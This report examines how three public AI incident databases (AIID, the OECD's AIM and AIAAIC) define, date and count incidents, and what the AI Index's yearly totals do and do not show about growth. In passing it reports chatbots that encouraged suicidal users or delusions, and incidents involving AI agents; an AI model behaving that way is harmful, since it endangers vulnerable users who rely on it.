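# Counts and growth of recorded AI incidents in public databases

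## What counts as an AI incident, and who does the counting?

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms someone or something. For example, a driverless car kills a pedestrian, or police arrest an innocent man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. Since 2019, several groups have kept public lists of such events, and journalists and policymakers quote the yearly totals as a measure of how fast AI harm is growing. The press usually takes these totals from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI.

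Researchers draw mostly on three public databases. Editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds its entries in the news automatically. The AIAAIC Repository, short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is the oldest and covers the broadest range of subjects. AIM showed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, while AIID, which is older, had assigned fewer than 2,000 incident numbers. Much of that gap comes from differences in their rules for inclusion and methods of collection.

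### The AI Incident Database

AIID began at the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and non-profits. Its founder, the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor, complained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that AI developers kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of them. A few individuals had lists on Google Docs and GitHub, but these were hard to search, and each reflected one person's view of what mattered.

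McGregor modelled AIID on practice in aviation and on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a catalogue that gives every software security flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. In aviation, an "accident" involves death or substantial damage, while an "incident", such as a cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly, only raises the risk of one. AIID adopted the catalogue's numbering. Like aviation, it records near misses, but it files them under the same heading as actual harm. The database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 news stories and other documents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which was set up for the purpose, now runs it, with McGregor as executive director and Daniel Atherton as lead editor.

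AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The harm is "alleged" because editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true.

An entry starts with a source. Anyone can send one in through a form on the site, and the editors also look for cases themselves. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out what happens next. The editor files the source as a report, with its own title, author and date, and then searches the existing entries by name, place and distinctive phrase in case the event is already there. If it is, the editor attaches the report to the existing entry and the number of incidents stays where it was. If it is not, the case has to pass five questions:

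1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system in it?
3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

A case that passes gets an incident ID, a number with a short neutral summary attached. Later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings about the same event go under that number.

Most of the difficult decisions concern questions three and four. On cause, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a company's AI project leaks employee records because of ordinary bad access controls, the leak doesn't count, because no AI system caused it. On harm, the threshold is low, but product errors and annoyance don't meet it. An invented legal citation is a product error if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but an incident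 if it appears in a court filing. A chatbot outage doesn't count, even if thousands of people complain, unless someone can document a consequence worse than annoyance. For a near miss to count, something outside the system has to prevent the harm. AIID counts a case where a robot behaves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

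The AI Incident Database has no fixed definition of AI because, it explains, computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on one. It accepts or rejects cases under a growing set of rules, and the current version dates from 1 October 2026. Expanding the rules over time is a sensible way to run an archive, but it means that entries from 2021 and 2026 were not judged by exactly the same rules.

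Very few people add and edit incidents. The site lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. Its leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor, Khoa Lam, with 93. The number of incidents added each month therefore depends partly on how much time Atherton has.

### Reports, incidents and the size of one incident

Anyone quoting AIID needs to know whether a total counts reports or incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. That is an average of about four reports per incident, so mistaking the report total for the incident total overstates the number of incidents fourfold. The overstatement is also uneven, because incidents that interest the press get more reports. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports before the database opened,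 and McGregor expected thousands more. He treated the number of reports on an incident as a rough proxy for public interest in it.

The incident ID is also a poor substitute for a count. IDs had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, but editors merge duplicates and retire the extra IDs, so the highest ID can exceed the number of live incidents. The ID also doesn't show when an incident happened. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the harmful event or, for a long-running episode, by the first documented harm, and to use the date of a lawsuit or an article only as a fallback. Incident 1824, which entered the database in November 2026, concerns a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software and began operating in 2022. An entry like that can raise the total for a much earlier year.

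One incident can cover many victims. Prosecutors say the ring in the same case defrauded more than 20,000 people, but AIID has one entry for it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 12 AIID entries for 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal users or failed to discourage them. They estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, since a few described whole populations of users and others a single death. The people who run AIID know this problem well, as McGregor is a co-author of the paper.

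*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions to the AI Incident Database that did not meet its criteria for an incident. The editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, none of which documented a misidentification. They could have counted the cameras themselves as a harm to privacy, but the checkpoint's human guards would arguably impose much the same harm without them, so the case would fail the test that AI caused the harm. The editors therefore added a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The database includes issues but does not give them incident IDs.

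The checkpoints could also pose the opposite problem. If every misidentification came to light and needed its own entry, the editors would have more entries than they could handle. So they added the "variant", a further event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. A variant takes the known incident's number plus a suffix.

Deciding whether an event is a new incident or part of an existing one takes judgment. Editors may open a new incident when adding the event to an old one would hide a different place or set of actors. The October 2026 rules also allow separate IDs for a disinformation campaign and a single episode within it, if each is useful to someone searching. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case with no clear answer.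 A discriminatory algorithm helped the tax authorities accuse thousands of families of fraud, some lost their children to foster care, and nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. AIID records the scandal as one incident, though an editor could defend recording one per family.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD took a different approach with AIM, which opened in 2023. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process with no human readers. AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". Each day, AIM takes the roughly 1,000 events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car".

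Language models handle the remaining steps. A small one, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat this process on the individual articles, and the majority result decides the classification, so an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and assigns labels for country, type of harm and severity. Finally, the software retrieves the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the event is added to AIM as a new entry. The OECD's methodology page gives the number of new entries per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

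The final step can count one event more than once. AIM keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and the OECD concedes that anything later is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This matters because court cases run for years. On 2 December 2026, AIM logged an incident in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had trained on pirated books and agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement dates from 2025, but a new story had appeared about a Croatian novelist whose work was among the books. An AIID editor would have added that story to the existing incident.

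AIM's categories come from a paper that the OECD published in May 2024. An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
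- harm to property, communities or the environment

An **AI hazard** is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms.

The OECD also has a category of **serious incident** for the gravest cases, and European law imposes duties for a very similar category. The EU AI Act's version, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. AIM's headline total is not limited to incidents this serious. Its incidents for 1 December 2026 include AI-generated pictures that started a rumour that two South Korean actors were dating.

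The two databases classify near misses differently. AIID's Incident 8 concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and the editors count it as an incident because only circumstances outside the system prevented a crash. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so by its wording the same event is a hazard. Paeth and colleagues planned to align AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but that would not resolve this difference because AIID classifies near misses as incidents.

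The larger difficulty is how broadly "plausibly" can be interpreted. Of the twenty newest entries in AIM in early December 2026, ten were incidents and ten were hazards. Only two of the hazards mainly concerned events: a foiled cyberattack on two Greek ministries, and Chinese companies' use of desktop graphics chips to get around American export controls. The other eight were warnings or forecasts from people or institutions. For example, Elon Musk said in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction, and Denmark's central bank said that AI was raising cyber and market risks in the financial sector. The Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes, and the ratings agency Fitch published a stress test in which no company lost its rating.

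Twenty entries from two busy days is a small sample, and the share of hazards may well differ over a longer period. But AIM's headline total combines incidents and hazards, so anyone who cites it as a number of "AI incidents" is also counting speeches. The OECD's tagline for the site, "automated media discourse monitor", describes it more accurately than most people who use it do.

The exact rules the models apply are also unclear. AIM prints a machine-written reason for each entry's label, and some of these reasons refer to the classes "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which do not appear on the methodology page. Before November 2024, AIM used older machine learning techniques, and the OECD is still relabelling entries from those years with the newer method.

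### The AIAAIC Repository

Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, started the third list in June 2019. It began as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI and has since become an independent public resource, according to the *AIAAIC Repository* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. This origin explains much of the list's scope, because a company's reputation can suffer from a controversy in which nobody was hurt, and as badly from a crude scoring formula as from a neural network.

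AIAAIC records "controversies" as well as incidents, and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. By its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, an incident happens suddenly, comes to public notice and amounts to some kind of disruption, loss or crisis. The harm may be actual or only potential, so near misses count. In its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in cases of demonstrable harm and in backlashes to which real or perceived secrecy about a system contributed. Neither of the other databases has a criterion like the second. The form asks for the system's name, the organisations behind it, where the story spread, and links to trustworthy coverage. Reviewers then check the submission against the repository's user guide.

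The repository's spreadsheet had more than 1,000 entries, according to a note by the journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine that beSpacific reprinted. Its incidents are harder to count because it also has separate entries for AI systems and datasets, including GPT-4 and a well-known collection of face photographs.

The lists use three very different units, so they can't simply be added together. Sidhu and colleagues list the underlying questions as open problems for the whole field: whether harm that never happened should count, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

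### A bus and a warning

A driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall at 11:31 on 9 November 2026. It was the first day of a public trial. The bus was carrying six passengers, an operator and a safety officer, and nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and published a notice with the time, the place and the words "cause unknown".

The bus collision is Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database, with the city's notice as its source. It easily qualifies because it was a specific event, an automated driving system was steering, and the bus struck property. When Toyooka announces the cause, an editor will add the announcement to the same entry.

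AIM works from news outlets, so it would not pick up the crash from the city's notice alone. If the press covered the crash, the models would classify it as an incident or a hazard. Damage to a wall is harm to property, which makes the crash an incident, but articles that emphasize the lack of injuries could shift the models' vote to hazard. If an investigation reported its findings months later, AIM might well record them as a second entry. AIAAIC could count the crash as an incident because of the disruption alone, provided that someone submitted it or an editor noticed it.

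AIM recorded Musk's warning of 2 December as a hazard, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm and the general public as the affected party. In AIID, the warning fails the first of the five questions because nothing happened, and the rules exclude forecasts and speculative scenarios. At most, an editor might file the article as an issue, which would not change the number of incidents. AIAAIC's definition requires a sudden event, and its form has fields for the system involved and its developer. A remark about AI in general identifies neither, but if it set off a public dispute over a particular company's product, AIAAIC could record the dispute as a controversy.

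## How many incidents have been recorded, and how fast is the number growing?

The latest AI Index reports 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, based on data from AIID. AIM, which collects far more cases, also shows a rise. The rate of growth is harder to determine because the AI Index changed databases between two editions and AIID keeps adding incidents to years that the Index has already covered.

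### The AI Index totals

The AI Index comes out each spring and has a chapter that covers incidents. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) used the count from AIAAIC. The next three chapters, all titled *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024; Reuel, 2025; Stanford HAI, 2026), used AIID.

| Edition | Latest year counted | Incidents | Growth as published | Count for the year before | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
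| 2023 | 2021 | 260 | 26 times the 2012 figure | not given | AIAAIC |
| 2024 | 2023 | 123 | up 32.3% | 93 (implied) | AIID |
| 2025 | 2024 | 233 | up 56.4% | 149 (implied) | AIID |
| 2026 | 2025 | 362 | up from 233 | 233 | AIID |

The implied counts follow from the published percentages.

The long-run multiples are the weakest numbers in these chapters. Ngo's "26 times" implies that AIAAIC had about 10 cases for 2012. The 2024 edition says that incidents had grown "over twentyfold" since 2013, which implies that AIID had at most six for that year. Adding three missed cases to a base of six would cut the multiple from about 20 to about 14. Neither database existed in the early 2010s, so someone had to go back and find every incident they list from those years. Both chapters note that older incidents may be underreported.

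The Index is also sometimes imprecise about years. The 2024 edition's highlights use the sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift as an example of the incidents counted for 2023, but according to the same chapter, they surfaced in January 2024.

### The change of database

Ngo's chart stopped at 2021 because AIAAIC vets submissions slowly and the cases from 2022 were not ready. The next edition took its 2023 count from the other database, so the two headline figures, 260 for 2021 and 123 for 2023, do not show that AI incidents fell by half.

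Stanford HAI notes that AIID's annual count stayed under 100 until 2022, so AIAAIC had at least two and a half times as many cases as AIID for 2021. Much of the difference is probably because AIAAIC also includes controversies and cases involving ordinary algorithms.

The 2024 edition mentions AIAAIC only in a footnote, as another database of AI incidents, but the 2026 edition cites AIID's "reliability and stable incident records" as the reason for relying on it. According to the next footnote, AIID's totals keep changing, including those for previous years. The two statements are compatible because an incident normally keeps its number and page even as more incidents are added for a given year.

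Our World in Data, a statistics site, republishes the Index's series as a chart that still has labels from the old database, AIAAIC. *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) uses AIID as its source, but "incidents and controversies" is AIAAIC's phrase. The caption gives two examples, a fake video of the Ukrainian president surrendering and American prisons monitoring inmates' calls. Both appear in Ngo's chapter as AIAAIC cases. The next version of the data, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), has a new description that fits AIID but keeps AIAAIC's phrase in the title. AIID has no category for controversies, so the title implies a broader count than the chart shows.

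The later editions give no AIAAIC count, so readers can't use the Index to check AIID's growth since 2022 against AIAAIC, the database the Index used before.

### Backfilling

A second problem is that a year's count can change after it is published. The Index's 2025 edition reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, which implies about 149 in 2023. The 2024 edition had reported 123 for that year. Between the two editions, AIID's editors added a net 26 incidents to 2023, raising that year's total by 21%.

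The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* says that users "should not treat the AIID as a static data product". But a printed report records the counts as of one date, and readers then compare these fixed counts with one another.

Comparing the 123 incidents in the Index's 2024 edition with the 233 in its 2025 edition gives growth of 89% instead of 56.4%. The advantage of this comparison is that both numbers are first counts, published in the spring after the year they cover. The 56.4% probably understates the growth, because editors had spent an extra twelve months adding incidents to the earlier year and had only begun adding them to the later one. However, the 89% would also go up if the editors had got through more of their backlog by the second count than by the first.

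The 2026 edition gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same figure as the 2025 edition. The newer edition almost certainly reuses the old count, because the AI Incident Database (AIID) kept adding incidents from 2024 long after the 2025 edition came out. The database added four between May and July 2026 and another in September 2026, an October 2024 knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. A new count would come to 233 again only if merged and deleted entries had exactly offset the late additions.

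Growth between first counts slowed from 89% to 55%, with the 55% being the rise from 233 to 362 incidents. The 56.4% figure does not compare two first counts, so putting it beside the 55% makes growth look steady.

An updated total for 2024 would make the latest rise smaller. If the 2024 total grew by 21% in its second year, as the 2023 total did, it would be about 282, and the rise to 362 would be 28%. But the totals for some years change much less. Surfshark (2023), a company that sells privacy software, found 91 incidents for 2022 in AIID data it collected in June 2023, and the 2024 edition of the Index implies 93. If the 2024 total changed that little, the rise would be about 52%.

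| Period | Growth within one edition | Growth between first counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 32% | 35% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 56% | 89% |
| 2024 to 2025 | perhaps 28% to 52% | 55% |

The 35% figure uses Surfshark's count of 91 as the first count for 2022. AIID grew in every period by either method, but a growth rate means little unless the method is stated.

The figure of 362 is already out of date too. From May to July 2026, editors added 41 incidents from 2025, which brings that year's total to about 403, not counting any added since.

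### New incident IDs since mid-2025

The annual counts end with 2025, so the best guide to AIID's growth in 2026 is the incident ID, which editors assign as they work. Atherton lists the new IDs every two or three months in a blog series, *AI Incident Roundup*. The table below uses the roundup for June and July 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and the later instalments of November 2025 and February, May and August 2026. The last row uses the number on the database's home page in mid-November 2026.

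| Period | Incident IDs | New IDs | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | | over 60 | over 30 |
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | about 60 |

The pace of additions barely changed for nine months, then rose sharply and was still rising in the autumn. Editors added about 80 IDs in the seven weeks from the end of July to around 19 September, when the newest ID was 1697, and about 130 in the next eight weeks.

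This table mostly counts older events. Atherton gives a date for nearly every incident in the May–July 2026 batch, so all 148 can be sorted by when they happened.

| Date of the incident | New IDs, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 8 |
| 2024 | 4 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| No date given | 4 |

Only 56 of the 148 incidents (38%) are dated within the three months when the editors added them. One of the oldest is the wrongful arrest of a woman in Maryland in June 2021, allegedly because of a facial recognition match. The batch also leaves out several incidents involving AI agents that happened or drew more coverage in late July, because the editors processed them after the cut-off. Those fall into the next batch.

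Some of the dates are rough. Two incidents are dated 1 January 2020, which suggests that the editors knew only the year. A four-year campaign of deception against a Welsh teenager is dated July 2026, presumably because the press reported it then.

Each batch also reflects what the editors choose to look for. While reading about fake videos around Kosovo's election in June 2026, Atherton became curious about what the foreign press had missed and worked backwards through local reports. As a result, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Six of the 15 date from 2025 and so raised that year's total. Atherton says that such clusters, including the batch's driverless-car incidents and older chatbot cases, do not measure how often harm occurred in a country or period.

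Editors added 467 IDs between the start of February and mid-November 2026. In the May–July batch, 61% of the incidents happened in 2026. If that share held for all 467, AIID would have had roughly 300 incidents for 2026 by mid-November, including a few that editors added in January. That is fewer than the 362 for 2025, though several months of additions remain before the next AI Index. One batch is weak evidence for a forecast, but it does show that the pace of new IDs can nearly double while the annual count rises much more slowly.

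Newer incidents also have fewer reports each. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed a snapshot of AIID with 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident. The March 2026 totals in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* are 42% higher for incidents but only 16% higher for reports. Even if every new report concerned a new incident, the new incidents would average fewer than two reports each. Older incidents have had longer to collect reports, so some of this gap will close.

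### The OECD's monthly figures

AIM records about ten times as many incidents as AIID. Stanford HAI's chart of AIM's monthly counts runs from 2020 to January 2026, when AIM recorded 435 incidents, its highest monthly count up to then. The six-month average was 326 a month, which would come to about 3,900 incidents a year, compared with 362 in AIID for 2025.

The peak falls in the last full month of the chart, so later months may have been higher. The running total on AIM's front page allows a rough check. The total was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from 14 September 2026, 19,051 when it was from 14 November and 19,565 when it was from 2 December. That is about 23 new entries a day up to mid-November and 29 a day after that, compared with 14 incidents a day in January.

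The two sets of figures count different things, so they don't show that the rate has doubled. The AI Index's chart links to a search of AIM that covers only entries labelled "AI incident". The running total on AIM's front page also includes hazards, which made up half of the twenty newest entries in early December. If hazards made up half of all new entries since September, AIM was adding about 350 incidents a month up to mid-November and about 430 a month in the following weeks, neither of which is above January's 435. The true share of hazards could easily be higher or lower, so this doesn't prove that the monthly number of incidents has levelled off. But the growth in AIM's total during 2026 isn't evidence that the monthly number is still climbing.

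Stanford HAI concludes that AIID and AIM both show "a consistent and sharp increase". Both did rise over the period it covers, but the AIM part of the chart calls for some caution because the OECD is still relabelling entries from before November 2024. Relabelling could change the counts for those earlier months, and therefore the slope. It could also change the running total without any new event.

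The two databases' dating rules also affect their totals. A lawsuit in 2026 over a death in 2024 adds to AIID's count for 2024, but AIM may log it under 2026. A high monthly count in AIM may therefore partly reflect court hearings and anniversaries of earlier events. AIID's count for a given year can keep growing long after that year ends.

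## What kinds of incident make up the rise since ChatGPT?

Most of the rise comes from people using AI to deceive or humiliate other people, usually with fake videos, voices or images. AIID's yearly count has roughly quadrupled since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But chatbots account for a fairly small part of the increase, and the mix of incidents was already changing before ChatGPT came out.

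Most early incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) were accidents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) labelled 100 of them using a scheme they created in 2021. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 accidents, 4 deliberate or expected outcomes and 24 unclear cases. Self-driving cars, recommendation engines and facial recognition were among the most common applications. Google had developed the system in 18 cases, more than any other company. CSET rated the harm as negligible in 46 cases, and people died in 8.

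### What the MIT tracker shows

The best source on how the mix has changed since then is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label every incident in AIID. The model assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains. It also records whether the harm was intentional and whether a person or an AI system caused it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, reports four trends from 2021 to 2025:

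- The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year.
- The share caused by an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell.
- Incidents involving video, voice and image generators have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of the total.
- The share of intentional harm rose every year, as did the share caused by people rather than AI.

The project gives few yearly percentages for these trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, which uses an earlier version of the data, attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 were classified as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The Initiative's *Timeline* of subcategories shows that very few recent malicious incidents were cyberattacks.

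The "fraud" subcategory also covers plagiarism, blackmail and the creation of humiliating or sexual images, according to its definition on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. It therefore groups a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate with a gang selling fake investments.

Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article based on the tracker. Combining that figure and the 57% share with the AI Index's totals gives a rough breakdown of the rise.

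| | 2022 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | about 26 | about 206 | about 180 |
| All other incidents | about 67 | about 156 | about 89 |
| Total | 93 | 362 | 269 |

By this estimate, malicious use accounts for about two thirds of the increase. Other kinds of incident also more than doubled, so a falling share of capability failures doesn't mean AI systems are failing less often. The numbers are approximate because editors were still adding incidents from 2025 when MIT and TIME published their figures.

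### ChatGPT or deepfakes?

Before 2023, the most common systems in AIID included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation algorithms. Booth reports that since then, more incidents have been linked to deepfake video than to all three combined. Deepfakes are realistic fakes of real people, and they can be made without a chatbot.

Image generators have existed since about 2017, as Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, but incidents involving pornographic fakes surged once "nudify" apps and pornographic video generators became easy to find online. The tracker's trends also suggest there was no clean break when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, because intentional harm was already gaining share between 2021 and 2022. Easier access to image, voice and video tools explains more of the rise than ChatGPT's release does, although the release is a convenient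 start date.

Chatbots had a more visible effect in 2025, when incidents rose in the tracker's "human-computer interaction" domain, which includes delusions that chatbots encouraged. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell that year, according to Booth. Before the latest update, an MIT AI Risk Initiative summary listed false or misleading information as a growing share of incidents since 2022, but the current summary omits that trend.

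The spread of deepfakes has also made it harder to say whose technology caused the harm. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, the coverage implicates Meta but doesn't identify the tool the scammers used.

### Severe incidents

The tracker also rates the severity of each incident on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, across the 13 categories in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which include physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. Incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories have increased every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page. The AI Index's 2025 edition puts the growth in AIID's total over the same period at 56%, so severe incidents seem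 to have grown faster than the total. Malicious actors account for a growing share of the severe incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected* page reports that high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk rose sharply in 2024. Far fewer people may be harmed than exposed, because a fake video on a large platform can reach millions and deceive only a few. But malicious incidents that harmed more than 1,000 people also increased.

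The scale rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. This may also be why only one incident is rated above negligible for direct environmental damage, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page notes.

### How reliable are the labels?

Simon Mylius built the tracker, which he describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The software calls a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the reports, summarizes them, lists the harms and chooses the categories. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short reason for every decision, so that people can trace mistakes.

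Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On a five-level scale, an error that large could easily move an incident into or out of the "severe" group.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and labelled them independently, following the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a joint answer for each label. The researchers compared the labels from eight language models with those joint answers.

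The two experts didn't agree very well on severity. Their ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A score of 0.31 counts as "fair" agreement under the usual guidelines.

Two raters can agree most of the time and still get a low kappa if nearly all the correct ratings are "negligible", because chance alone would produce many matches. This may have happened here, since the experts rated each incident for ten types of harm and few incidents cause more than two or three. Even so, a severity trend based on such ratings needs a wide margin of error.

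Several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, risk domain and cause, although the experts agreed little on severity. The models did worst at assigning the risk levels in the EU AI Act, where the experts had scored 0.56 and four of the eight models scored below zero. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the experts' level on all five sets of labels. But they developed and tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the result may not hold for others. With so few incidents, changing one label can also move a match rate by ten percentage points.

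The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing, and will relabel the whole database. Relabelling can itself change the trends. In an early set of labels, 416 of 988 incidents (42%) were intentional. In the later version, where malicious actors made up 35% of incidents, 51% of about 1,217 were intentional. If the old labels had not changed, about nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be intentional, but only 57% of the incidents from 2025 were malicious. Intentional harm is a broader category than malicious use, which could explain some of this gap, but it is more likely that some old incidents were also relabelled.

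The shift towards malicious use is still credible because it is large and random labelling errors would tend to hide such a trend rather than create one. The severity findings deserve much less confidence.

### The CSET harm taxonomy

CSET labelled AIID incidents by hand, using a stricter definition of AI harm than the database does. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) lists four required elements: someone or something that suffers harm, the actual or potential harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. As under AIID's own rules, the AI doesn't have to be the only cause, but the harm must depend on its behaviour.

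In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after maintenance. The train used AI, but this was not AI harm because the AI didn't cause the crash. AI harm did occur in 2018, when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software struggled to recognize a jaywalker as a pedestrian. A system can also cause AI harm without malfunctioning, as when someone uses it to make deepfake pornography.

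The taxonomy also divides harm into two types. **Tangible harm** is material harm that other people can observe and verify, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. **Intangible harm**, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, can't be observed directly. Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this harmed the fans or the referee or only annoyed them.

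Two CSET annotators labelled each incident independently, and a colleague then reviewed the result. For tangible harm, they separated actual harm from near misses and more distant risks. They didn't attempt this for intangible harm because the reports rarely had enough detail.

Most incidents in AIID have no CSET labels. CSET says it labeled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped labeling. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 AIID incidents with CSET labels and described the framework as an illustration of what annotation could do.

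Counts on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page depend a lot on how harm is defined. Annotators assigned 268 sector labels, but only 174 belong to incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. This suggests that about a third of the annotated incidents don't meet it, although an incident can have more than one sector. In law enforcement, 14 of 16 labels belong to incidents that meet the definition, compared with 6 of 15 in education. Race was the most common basis for unequal treatment, with 43 incidents in the full set and 37 that meet the definition.

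CSET didn't choose these incidents at random, and it stopped before most of the recent rise. Hoffmann therefore drew a random sample of 200 incidents from AIID for her 2025 study. She linked 89 of them to AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions or bias, and found that most harm was unintentional. In another 48, someone had meant to cause harm, but she couldn't tell whether they had misused an ordinary AI system or used one built for that purpose.

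Hoffmann's sample and definitions explain at least part of the apparent conflict between her result and MIT's finding that about half of incidents are intentional. Her sample covered the whole database, including the early years, when accidents made up a large share of incidents, and she treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. Her "AI failures" also include biased systems, many of which MIT puts under discrimination. Both results are consistent with accidents having accumulated over many years while deliberate harm makes up most of the newest cases.

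### The newest additions

Atherton sorts each batch of new AIID incidents by hand, so his groups can be used to check the tracker for 2026. The table shows his groups for two recent batches, with similar groups combined.

| Type of incident | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
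| Physical systems, such as robotaxis | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 9 | 11 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
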